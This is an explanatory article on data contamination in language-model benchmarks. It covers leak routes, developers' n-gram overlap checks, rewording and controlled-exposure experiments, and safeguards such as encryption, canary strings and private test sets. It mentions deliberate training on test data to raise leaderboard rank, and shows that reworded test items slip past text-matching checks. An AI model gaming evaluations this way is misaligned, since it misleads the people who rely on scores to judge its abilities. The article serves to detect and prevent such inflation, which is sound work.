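# Reporting and Handling Contaminated Evaluations in NLP Research

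## What contamination is and why a score does not reveal it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers and a rule for scoring responses. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One of the best known, MMLU, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Contamination occurs when a model gets test items, or information that gives away their answers, by some means other than using the ability being tested. This can raise its score without any gain in that ability.

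Contamination is usually explained by comparison with an exam. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. Their marks do not show which student had the key. Language models present a further difficulty because outsiders usually cannot inspect their training data.

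### Training data, test data and who chooses them

An old safeguard against this in machine learning is to divide the data into three parts. The developer uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, and the development (or validation) set to choose between versions and settings. The developer keeps the test set aside until the final scoring. *CFM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models of wireless channels, applies this rule strictly and forbids developers to use test data to guide any decision, or even to compute the averages used to prepare the other data. As long as the test items are new to the model, its score on them is a fair estimate of how it will do on other new items of the same kind.

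Statisticians recommended locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recounts. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academics, warns that a public test set becomes less reliable even if every team uses it only once, because the best of many models may just happen to fit those items. Even so, rankings held up well for years. Image-recognition models ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, as on the much bigger ImageNet, although their accuracies differed. At that time, competing teams commonly used the same training data as well as the same test data.

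With language models, the people who choose the test are usually no longer the people who choose the training data. A developer first pretrains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the web and often trillions of tokens long. This produces a base model. The developer then tunes it on a smaller, more selective body of material, such as instructions with good answers, so that it follows requests. Pretraining costs so much that most researchers test models that somebody else built, sometimes choosing the test years before or after the developer chose the training data. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, point out that developers cannot know every dataset on which someone may test their model. The researcher who runs the test often cannot find out whether its items were in the training data.

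### How test data reaches a model

The simplest way for test items to enter training data is through copies on the web. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of text and called a test item "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches occurred there. In DCLM-baseline, a public collection for pretraining, 27.7% of the MMLU questions they sampled were dirty. Newer tests also turn up in web text. Of the 30 problems in AIME-2024, from an American mathematics competition, the older collections contained none, but a web crawl from early 2025 contained three. Some benchmark items originally came from websites. Quiz sites reused others, and blogs or papers quoted some as examples.

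A benchmark can leak through its source documents even if nobody copies the benchmark itself. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software faults for a model to repair, taken from public code repositories on which many developers train their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose hidden tests required a setting named `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly specify. The reasoning of OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 still mentioned the setting and included information found in the software's release notes.

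Tuning data is a less obvious route to contamination. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster training of AI agents, notes that the makers of SWE-smith, a set of programming practice tasks, used a SWE-bench Verified problem statement as a style example when they generated new problem descriptions. A check that the practice tasks and the benchmark come from different repositories would miss this. Developers also tune models on text written by other models, which can pass on test content if the model that wrote the text was contaminated.

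Test data can also leak through users, which is called indirect data leaking. When a researcher tests a chatbot by typing in the test questions, the company may train the next version on them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible case from early 2023, when ChatGPT scored 12.5 points higher on a 2016 test set than the version released two months earlier. Leaked user input would explain the jump, but so would an ordinary improvement to the model.

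The last route does not involve training. A model that can search the web may look up the answer during the test, which is acquired contamination. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the web-search form in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They found that on three common benchmarks, search agents directly found the dataset with its answers for about 3% of questions. Exposure can be much higher on old and widely copied tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini Deep Research on 100 questions from a medical benchmark. For 60 of them, it visited pages that contained both the question and its answer.

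All of this can happen by accident, but *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists deliberate inclusion by people seeking a higher leaderboard rank.

### Contamination, overlap and benchmaxxing

Researchers define contamination differently. Ravaut and colleagues define it as any leakage of evaluation data into the training data, which excludes lookup during the test. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) count a model as contaminated only if it received a signal for the correct answer to at least one test item. This generally excludes a model trained on the questions without the answers, although its score will probably benefit. Sainz and colleagues include that case as one of three kinds of contamination. The broad definition given at the start is close to that of Angulo and colleagues, who consider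 prior access contamination when it lets a system achieve its score by some means other than the claimed ability.

Train-test overlap is the extent to which a benchmark's test data appears in the training data, whether or not this affects the score. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found 1% to 47% overlap on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Models generally did significantly better on the overlapping items in ARC and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense, but overlap made little difference on MMLU. One reason overlap can have little effect is that some matches are harmless. Of the test items that Xu and colleagues flagged as appearing in their crawl from early 2025, about 30% appeared without the correct answer and 3% were false alarms. For instance, the test question "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a stray line of dialogue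 in another collection.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes benchmaxxing as optimizing toward a benchmark, for example by writing similar practice questions or tuning a model to the expected answer format. This can raise a score even when the training data contains no test items. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) found that some high-scoring speech recognition models reproduced a benchmark's transcripts even where the audio contradicted them.

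Preparation of this kind can distort comparisons as badly as a leak. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. With equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned every model on the same practice material. Memorized test items were probably not the main cause, because the newer models had no lead on ARC and HellaSwag until the researchers recast the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, which produced a lead of similar size. The researchers regard such preparation as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and object only to comparing models that had different amounts of it. Angulo and colleagues, however, count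 it as contamination when a familiar pattern lets a model skip the intended reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that the overall effect is small. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities separately from benchmarks that developers optimize for and from other benchmarks. The first estimates were only slightly higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, the paper sorted the benchmarks roughly, counting one as optimized for if at least one leading laboratory had reported a score on it.

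### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 200 of which leaked into a model's training data. The model answers 95% of the leaked items correctly (190) and 60% of the other 800 (480). The developer reports the combined score of 67% (670 of 1,000), although the model's accuracy on items outside its training data is 60%.

In general, if *c* is the leaked share, *L* the accuracy on leaked items and *U* the accuracy on unseen ones, then

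reported score = *c* × *L* + (1 − *c*) × *U*

and the inflation is *c* × (*L* − *U*), here 0.2 × 35 = 7 percentage points. A reader of the published result knows only the left-hand side. Very different models fit the same figure:

| Share of items in training data | Correct on those items | Correct on unseen items | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 67% | 67% |
| 20% | 95% | 60% | 67% |
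| 40% | 95% | 48% | 67% |
| 40% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The models in the first two rows have the same reported score, but the first is clean and does 7 points better on new questions. A high overlap figure does not prove that a score is inflated either, since the last row has heavy overlap and no inflation. The usual error bars don't reveal inflation because they only reflect chance. With 1,000 items, the margin of error around a score of 67% is about 3 points either way. A longer test would shrink that margin but not the 7 points of inflation.

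The calculation assumes that the leaked items are about as hard as the rest, which auditors have to defend in practice. Wang and colleagues make the same assumption when they compare groups of questions, and their own results show how it can fail. On one medical benchmark, their agent scored 86% on questions for which its searches had turned up benchmark-related pages and 90% on the others. This is probably because harder questions led the agent to search more, and so to find such pages more often, rather than because exposure made it worse.

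### The harm to rankings and to research

Sainz and colleagues name two consequences. The first is that people rank models wrongly and prefer the contaminated one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives an example from November 2026, with four public base models and 20 benchmarks. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the highest average of the four, at 85.2. When the auditors gave no credit for items that the model could recite, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest. Their rule is strict, since the model might have solved some of those items unaided, but a lead that depends on them is weak evidence that the model is better.

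The second consequence, which worries Sainz and colleagues more, is that contamination can lead researchers to wrong conclusions. Many papers use a language model to test a hypothesis about language or about a method. For example, a team might test whether a model can pick out the names of people and companies in news reports without having trained on labelled examples. If the labelled test set was in the pretraining data, the model will probably do well whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is false, the team publishes a wrong conclusion, and researchers may drop a correct rival explanation.

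A leaked training set can also contaminate an evaluation. OpenAI included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data. Sainz and colleagues observe that GPT-4's GSM8K results are therefore not "zero-shot", meaning performance on a task for which the model had no examples. Comparing GPT-4 with other models trained on the same set would still be fair.

### What an outsider can inspect

Detecting contamination depends on access to the training data. Researchers can search published training data for the test items, which gives direct evidence of overlap, but few developers of leading models publish theirs.

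Others release only the weights, the trained model's parameters. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, read the probability it assigns to each token, or train it further, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. Releasing the weights does not make the training data public. The auditors of the four base models inferred the leaks from the text the models produced.

With a closed model, outsiders can only send in questions and study the outputs. Some services return token probabilities along with the text, which surveys call "gray-box" access, between "white-box" and "black-box". Ravaut and colleagues use "white-box" to mean access to the weights, but *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) also uses it for access to the training data.

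A model's outputs can reveal a leak, for example when it recites a test item word for word, but they are much weaker evidence that a model is clean. Sainz and colleagues left open whether a model that cannot recite a benchmark might still have trained on it. Only the developer of a closed model can search its training data, and Angulo and colleagues hold that the truthful entry on direct leakage for such models is often "unknown".

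## Developers' own overlap checks, from GPT-3 onward

Direct evidence that a closed model's training data overlaps with a benchmark has to come from the developer. Several developers have published such evidence since 2020, usually in a new model's technical report. They search the training data for pieces of each test item, score the model again on only the items without a match, and report the difference.

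### How the check works

The usual method is n-gram matching. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so "the cat sat on the mat" contains four 3-grams, from "the cat sat" to "on the mat". The check has five steps:

1. Convert the test items and the training text to the same format, for example by removing capitals and punctuation.
2. Search the training data for every n-gram in each test item.
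3. Give each item an overlap score, such as the share of its tokens that lie inside a matching n-gram, and flag the item if the score is above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is zero, a single match is enough.
4. Calculate the model's accuracy on the unflagged items, which form the clean subset.
5. Subtract this from the accuracy on the whole benchmark:

inflation estimate = score on all items − score on the clean subset

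If the check flags exactly the leaked items, the result equals the inflation *c* × (*L* − *U*) from the previous section. In the example there, a model scored 67% on 1,000 items, 200 of which had leaked, and 60% on the other 800, so the estimate is 7 points. If the check finds only 100 of the leaked items, the clean subset has 900 items, of which the model answers 575, or 63.9%, correctly (95 of the 100 missed leaks and 480 of the other 800). The estimate then falls to 3.1 points, less than half the true figure. Flagging too many items does less harm if the wrongly flagged ones are of ordinary difficulty, but it leaves a smaller clean subset and a noisier estimate.

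### What OpenAI reported for GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and discussed at length the overlap between its training data and benchmarks. They had tried to remove this overlap before training by searching the data for 13-word runs that also occurred in a benchmark and cutting out each one along with a 200-character window around it. They discarded any document that the cuts split into more than 10 pieces. They ignored runs that occurred in more than 10 training documents, because most were common phrases or legal boilerplate.

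A bug made GPT-3's overlap filter fail on long documents such as books. The team could not afford to train the model again, so it measured the overlap that remained. For most tasks it searched for shared n-grams of 8 to 13 words, depending on how short the benchmark's items were, and flagged an item after a single match.

GPT-3's strict overlap rule flagged more than half of the items on a quarter of the benchmarks. Four language-modelling benchmarks based on Wikipedia and one based on children's books were almost entirely in the training data, so Brown and colleagues withheld their results on them. On most other benchmarks, the clean subset gave nearly the same score as the full set. They concluded that either their rule had greatly overstated contamination or contamination had little effect. They put an asterisk beside the results on PIQA and Winograd, where they found some evidence of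 a problem.

### What OpenAI reported for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed two cases of benchmark data in training. Portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had entered the training set by accident, and OpenAI left out its BIG-bench results. OpenAI had deliberately added the GSM8K training data and part of the training set of MATH, a set of competition problems, to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. The report advised readers to treat GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM8K as between a few-shot result, where the model sees only a few examples in its prompt, and the result of tuning on the benchmark.

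OpenAI also changed its matching rule. It removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character stretches from each test item, and flagged the item if any of them occurred in the pretraining data. This takes less computation than searching for every n-gram, but it examines at most 150 characters of an item and can miss a copy whose wording differs slightly. The check generally used only the question, so it could not determine whether the answer had leaked too. OpenAI did not check the data from the later training on human feedback because it considered that dataset too small to be likely to contain any particular question.

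The check flagged 25% of HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on all the tasks and 65.58% on the clean ones, so the estimated inflation was 1.4 points. The report lists the change as −2.12%, which is relative to the full score. On MMLU, OpenAI estimated from a sample of 1,000 questions that about 0.6% overlapped, and did not report a score for the clean questions alone.

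### Different rules for a match

Other developers chose their own rules for checking overlap. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compiled these rules from reports up to 2024, including those on Google's PaLM and PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2.

| Model | Length of a match | When an item counts as contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 8 to 13 words on most tasks | One match |
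| PaLM (2022) | 8 tokens | More than 70% of its n-grams match |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 50 characters | Any of three random samples matches |
| PaLM 2 (2023) | 15 tokens on summarization tests | One match |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 10 tokens or more, allowing up to 4 mismatches | Separate results for thresholds of 20% and 80% of its tokens |

The percentages in these reports are therefore not comparable. OpenAI reported 0.6% for MMLU and Meta reported over 10% for Llama 2, but the two companies searched different data with different rules. The threshold also affects the results within one report. When Meta checked its 70-billion-parameter model with the 80% threshold, it flagged 8% to 11% of the items in HellaSwag and MMLU and estimated inflation of about 1 point. With the 20% threshold, it flagged 15% to 26% of HellaSwag and MMLU's humanities questions, and the estimate rose to as much as 3.1 points.

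### Why clean items may be easier or harder

Like the worked example in the previous section, the subtraction assumes that both groups of items are equally difficult. OpenAI's own figures show how doubtful this can be:

| Model and test | Items flagged | Score on all items | Score on clean items | Inflation estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, PIQA (physical common sense) | 29% | 82.3 | 79.3 | 3.0 |
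| GPT-3, DROP (reading comprehension) | 93% | 36.5 | 29.5 | 7.0 |
| GPT-3, QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | over 99% | 44.3 | 54.1 | −9.8 |
| GPT-4, HumanEval (programming) | 25% | 67.0 | 65.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4, LSAT (law school admission, multiple choice) | 39% | 76.0 | 83.6 | −7.6 |

Two of the estimates are negative. Seeing a question in training is unlikely to make a model much worse at answering it, so the cause is probably question difficulty or chance. QuAC's clean subset had only 38 of 7,353 items. On the LSAT, GPT-4 got 64% of the flagged questions right and 84% of the others. The flagged questions may have been harder, but OpenAI checked dozens of exams, so a few large gaps would occur by chance.

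The 7-point estimate for DROP is also misleading. Each question in DROP comes with a passage to read, and Brown and colleagues found that the matching training documents contained the passages but not the questions or answers. They thought the few remaining clean items were of a slightly different kind. In a word-reversal task, the check flagged palindromes such as "kayak". Removing these trivial items made the rest of the test harder, which falsely suggested contamination.

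There are general reasons to expect such differences. A well-known fact appears on many web pages, so a question about it is more likely both to match the training data and to be easy. Long items contain more n-grams, so they have more chances to match. The bias can also hide real inflation if the clean items are easier by about as much as memorization raised the score on the others. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but considered it unlikely because so many benchmarks showed almost no change.

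Comparing models of different sizes helped GPT-3's developers separate memorization from difficulty. On PIQA, a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop on the clean items. This suggested that the flagged items were easier for any model, perhaps because the workers who wrote them had copied from web pages. The developers could not prove this and kept the asterisk on the PIQA result.

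### Judging the rules by their effect

In most of these reports, the estimated effect of contamination was close to zero. Singh and colleagues asked whether contamination did little or the checks flagged the wrong items. They used 13 benchmarks to test seven models whose pretraining data they could access: four from Meta's Llama 1 family and three from the open Pythia family. Their method, ConTAM, assumes that a good rule flags the items on which a model actually has an advantage.

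For each rule, they raised the threshold step by step from 0 to 1, which moves items from the flagged group to the clean one, and recalculated the inflation estimate each time. They then picked the threshold with the highest value of

*z* = inflation estimate ÷ (σ / √*N*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the whole benchmark and *N* is the number of clean items. Dividing by the standard error keeps a large gap on a tiny clean subset from winning. By this formula, GPT-3's 3-point gap on PIQA has a *z* of about 2.8, which is more than chance would normally produce. The formula cannot tell memorization from a difference in difficulty, however.

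The estimates were much larger than those in most developers' reports. For the largest Llama 1 model (65 billion parameters), they reached about 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. They were at least 10 points on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The Pythia models gained less, roughly 2 to 8 points where there was an effect. On three of the 13 benchmarks, no model showed a significant effect under any rule.

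Two common choices had made the checks miss contaminated items: requiring long n-gram matches and ignoring matches that occurred only once in the training data. For the 65-billion-parameter model on PIQA, 68% of the items had some overlap with n = 8, but only 34% with n = 10, and the additional items found with n = 8 contributed to the inflation estimate.

Adding up every match in an item caused the opposite error, because stock phrases from unrelated documents can give a new mathematics problem a high overlap score. Singh and colleagues therefore proposed counting only the longest match. With this rule they found significant effects for 54 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with at most 37 under any of the three older rules. They recommend that developers report the share of items flagged, the inflation estimate and the threshold used to calculate it.

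These results make small estimates from rules with a long n hard to trust, but large estimates also need caution. Choosing the threshold and rule that produce the clearest gap tends to make the gap look big. It could also favour a rule that picks out easy items, a risk the paper acknowledges. On PIQA, for example, smaller Llama models gained at least as much from the flagged items as larger ones did. Singh and colleagues suggest that the larger models were already doing so well that they had little left to gain, but Brown and colleagues had taken a similar pattern in GPT-3 as a sign that the flagged items were easier. Nobody retrained the models without the matching text, so the estimates do not show which explanation is right.

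### Reworded test items

All of these rules compare text, so they can miss a reworded test item. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a strong model such as GPT-4 rewrite each test question, checked the result for matching n-grams, and asked for another version if there was a match. In one school mathematics problem, ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day". They then tuned models on the rewritten questions and tested the models on the originals.

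| Model and benchmark | Before tuning | After tuning on reworded items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| CodeLlama 13B, HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 |

Training on reworded test questions put a 13-billion-parameter model well above GPT-4's 67.0 on HumanEval. In a separate trial on three MMLU subjects, a 10-gram check found none of the reworded questions. Llama 2 13B also reached 80.9 on MMLU after training on the questions and answer options translated into Chinese.

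One alternative is to compare the meanings of texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. But no single similarity cutoff worked for every subject, because unrelated questions in abstract algebra resemble each other more than unrelated questions in sociology do. Yang and colleagues used embeddings only to find the closest training examples for each test item, then asked GPT-4 whether any of them was a reworded version of the item. On the three MMLU subjects, this method scored at least 0.94 out of 1 on F1, which accounts for both missed items and false alarms.

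Some real training sets also contain reworded test items. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model, contained versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. Even the MATH benchmark's own training set overlapped with its test set. One test question asks "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and a training question asks how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

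Not every such match is a leak. One of the CodeAlpaca matches is a task to sum the numbers from 1 to n, a standard beginner's exercise that anyone might write independently. The score gains are an extreme case, since the Llama 2 models were trained on the reworded MMLU questions 16 times just before the test. The experiment shows that a model can pass the usual text check and still have a badly inflated score, but not how much a few reworded copies on the web would raise a score.

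### Exposing models on purpose

A controlled experiment avoids the problem of unequal items. Researchers choose which test items to include in a model's training data, then compare its score with that of a similar model trained without them. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, did this for machine translation, with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They first removed the roughly 10% of test examples that already overlapped with their public training data, then trained a baseline model of each size on 325 billion tokens. Next, they resumed training from saved intermediate versions of these models with test examples mixed in. They trained more than 40 variants per size, changing what test material they added, when they added it, and how many copies they used (1, 10 or 100).

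The team measured the results mainly in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. Training on the original sentences paired with their translations raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by up to 30 points and the smaller model's by at most about 9. To check whether the models had become better translators, the team also tested them on the following year's test set, which was not in their training data. The gains on the leaked set were up to 26 points larger, so most of the improvement came from contamination rather than better translation.

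Exposure to only the originals or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects. This supports the GPT-3 report's judgement about a German–English test, 25% of which Brown and colleagues had flagged. They found only one-sided matches, mostly snippets about events in the news. The result also shows that a check that ignores the answers, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4, groups nearly harmless matches with the ones that matter.

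Timing also had a strong effect. When the larger model was trained on 100 copies of a German–English test early on, its score rose to about 70, then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Spreading the copies evenly through training, which is closer to what happens with web data, inflated the final score the most. Kocyigit and colleagues therefore question whether experiments that add test data only at the end of training, as Yang and colleagues did, exaggerate the effect of ordinary contamination. Their own study is limited because they had the resources for only one training run per condition, so they relied on averages across languages.

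The effect also depends on the number of copies. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved hardly any more problems than clean models. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum because they were reciting solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to those of clean models, which were close to zero.

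Another experiment found that the advantage can survive rewording. In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) built 2,048 new programming tasks in which the model had to choose one of four values. A private table determined the right value for each task, so a model that had not been trained on the table could only guess. For each combination of model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that modify a model. One was trained on the table entries for half of the tasks and the other on the rest. Every task then had one score from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter that was not, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not explain the advantage.

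Exposure raised accuracy for both models (Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B) in both languages (SQL and Python), by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from a chance-level baseline of about 25%. The gains were 3.2 to 10.3 points after rewording, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when the tasks also used different names for the data fields. The exact sizes are a poor guide to the effect on real benchmarks, because the adapters saw each entry many times and a model can usually work out part of a real test unaided.

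The two results on rewording probably differ because different things leaked. Schaeffer and colleagues' small models had memorized long solutions word for word, which they no longer produced when the question changed. In *LeakScale*, the models had learned a short fact that stayed true however the question was phrased. A model that does equally well on reworded questions may therefore still be contaminated.

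## Rules for publishing test data without leaking it

Overlap checks find leaked test items only after a developer has collected the training data. The people who create or use a benchmark can act earlier, by keeping the items out of training data in the first place. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, proposed three rules for them:

- Encrypt test files before uploading them, under a license that forbids people to distribute altered versions.
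- Do not send test data to a closed model unless the company offers a way to exclude it from training.
- Avoid test items whose solutions are on the internet, and publish the web context of any item taken from there.

### What the rules assume

Jacovi and colleagues treat test data as compromised if a crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) can reach it or a company may train on it. They make this strict assumption because outsiders can rarely rule out a leak. They also assume that a model inherits contamination from any model whose weights or outputs its developer used.

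Third, the rules assume that everyone involved is sincere. On this assumption, developers want clean tests too, and leaks result from limited resources or conflicting business interests rather than cheating. The rules therefore offer little protection against a developer who wants to train on the test.

Jacovi and colleagues considered two other existing defences too weak or too expensive. Some benchmarks publish the questions but keep the answers on a server that scores submissions. The questions can still leak, and a developer might have them labelled without knowing that they belong to a benchmark. Researchers also avoid such servers. Across five randomly chosen leaderboards, researchers had evaluated an average of 4.2 models per leaderboard on the development set without submitting results. The other defence is to write new questions after the developer has finished training the model,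 but those questions are no longer guaranteed to be unseen when the next model comes out.

### Encrypting the test files

A password-protected zip archive is enough to follow the first rule. Its creator can publish the password beside it, because the encryption only has to stop crawlers. A crawler that copies the archive gets scrambled data because it does not read the instructions and enter the password, which a researcher can do in seconds. Compression without a password is not safe, because some crawling systems unpack files automatically.

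The suggested license, CC BY-ND 4.0, lets people share the file but not distribute adaptations of it. Jacovi and colleagues admit that a court might not count a decrypted copy as an adaptation. The license mainly serves as instructions for honest users.

Encrypting test data takes almost no effort, but users can no longer browse the items on dataset sites such as Hugging Face. Jacovi and colleagues suggest posting a few unencrypted examples there and accepting that these may leak. Encryption's main weakness is that one careless user can decrypt the file and post it in plain text. It also can't protect benchmarks that have already been online for years, and an AI agent that can browse the web and run code might decrypt the file during the test.

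The same rule covers the examples in few-shot prompts, even though they look like training data, because they are used to measure how well a model performs after seeing any small set of examples. Authors print them in papers and reuse each other's, so a model may have seen a popular set many times in training. Its score with that set then no longer indicates how it would do with others. Jacovi and colleagues advise researchers not to publish such prompts in plain text, even in papers, and to write new ones if the old ones may have leaked. Writing new ones takes little work because a prompt contains only a few examples.

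### Refusing to test some closed models

Running a test once on a closed model can be enough to leak it indirectly, even if the test is brand new. The company cannot easily prevent this because the questions look like any other user's input. In 2023, OpenAI excluded data sent through certain APIs from training, but not data typed into ChatGPT. Google offered no such guarantee for its chatbot Bard.

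This is the most demanding of the three rules because a researcher who follows it gives up results on some of the most widely used models. Refusing to test them puts pressure on companies only if many researchers do it. Few did at first, and researchers sent ChatGPT millions of test items in its first year. As a compromise, Jacovi and colleagues suggest using less reliable "single-use" data, such as a reserved part of the training set. For arithmetic, a researcher could turn each problem into a template, fill in random numbers, test every model on that version and then discard it.

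One colleague who doesn't know the rule can leak the test data even if everyone else is careful, and only the company could detect the leak. Crowdworkers hired to label test items may also paste them into a chatbot to save time. Jacovi and colleagues advise anyone who leaks data by accident to announce it, tell the dataset's creators and replace the exposed items if possible.

### Avoiding answers that are already online

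Encryption cannot protect a test whose answers were public before the test existed. In some tests, for example, a model judges whether a product review is positive. The correct answer comes from the reviewer's star rating, which appears on the same web page as the review. A model may have learned both together, even if the finished dataset never leaked.

Labelling items by hand does not always help, because the page an item came from may still give away the answer. Jacovi and colleagues therefore want benchmark creators to release this context as documentation and discard items whose context reveals the answer. This takes extra work and rules out many cheap sources of labels.

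SWE-bench Verified shows what can happen when test answers aren't kept private. Its tasks use software bugs that programmers had already fixed in public, so every official solution was online from the start. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced official fixes or exact details of problem statements for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini gave details of the fix, including line numbers.

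### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker that benchmark creators put in their files. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) traces the idea to work by Carlini and colleagues in 2018. BIG-bench has one in every task. Developers can discard any document that contains the string, and outsiders can check whether a model reproduces it. Unlike encryption, a canary string leaves the files readable, but it keeps them out of training data only if developers filter for it.

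Canary strings have often failed to keep test data out of training data. The BIG-bench string did not keep the benchmark out of GPT-4's training data. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that GPT-4's base model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reproduce the string. More recently, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported the same for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

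A model that can reproduce the string may have learned it from blog posts about AI evaluation rather than from the benchmark. The evidence that GPT-4's base model trained on the benchmark is stronger, because the model reproduced large portions of the code for four of 19 tasks. Wherever a model learned the string, at least one document containing it probably got through the developer's filters.

Google chooses not to filter for canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this on the LessWrong post, explaining that Google instead removes text containing benchmark questions, including copies from which somebody has deleted the string. According to the post, however, Google can only search for benchmarks it has thought of, and may miss discussions that give away an answer without quoting the question. Each method catches documents that the other misses, and the commenter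 would have preferred to use both.

A detection rule also has to allow for a slightly misremembered string. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, uses a 28-character string and calculates

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other ÷ length of the longer text)

One wrong character gives a score of 1 − 1/28, or about 0.96. The first 22 characters are just the benchmark's name and the word "canary", which a model could guess. Guessing those correctly would give at least 0.79, so a match has to be much closer than that to count as evidence. The public repository and every private test item contain the same string, so it is hard to tell which of them leaked. Separate strings would avoid this.

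It is unclear how far the practice has spread. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) made a unique identifier or encryption one of their 46 quality criteria for benchmarks. *Excess Separability* (2026) stated that canary strings had not spread, citing their absence from ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU. But those four are older than the BIG-bench paper, so they are weak evidence about newer benchmarks.

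### Keeping the test set private

Many benchmark creators do not publish the real test items. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they commonly offer a public set for quick experiments and restrict access to a private one. This protects the test items from crawlers and careless users, but readers have to trust whoever holds the private set.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) published their methods, prompts and results for 53 models on M-GATE, a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages. They also planned to release 10 to 20 sample grammar items per language that were never in the live test. Other researchers can build a similar test, but they cannot rerun M-GATE to check a score.

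M-GATE uses grammar items chosen because they had fooled existing models. On 25 of them, models gave the right answer in fewer than 5% of runs. Linguists cross-checked the items, but an outsider cannot tell whether those 25 are very hard or wrongly labelled.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Software engineers judged 249 of them (34%) to be broken, for instance because the tests rejected correct solutions, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It could not have done this audit if all the tasks had been private.

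Private benchmarks also make it harder to share results. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used a restricted benchmark and deliberately did not store its questions. A scan before publication still found 5,669 matches with the question text in 198 files, because the models had restated the questions in their reasoning. Access to the raw outputs had to be restricted, though other researchers would need them to recompute the results from scratch.

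A private test also stops being fully private when its owner runs it on a closed model. Burkert and colleagues chose terms that rule out training or data retention where they could, but some companies do not offer such terms. The team also reuses the same items, so the exposure grows over time. The models receive the sentences without the correct answers, which reduces the risk.

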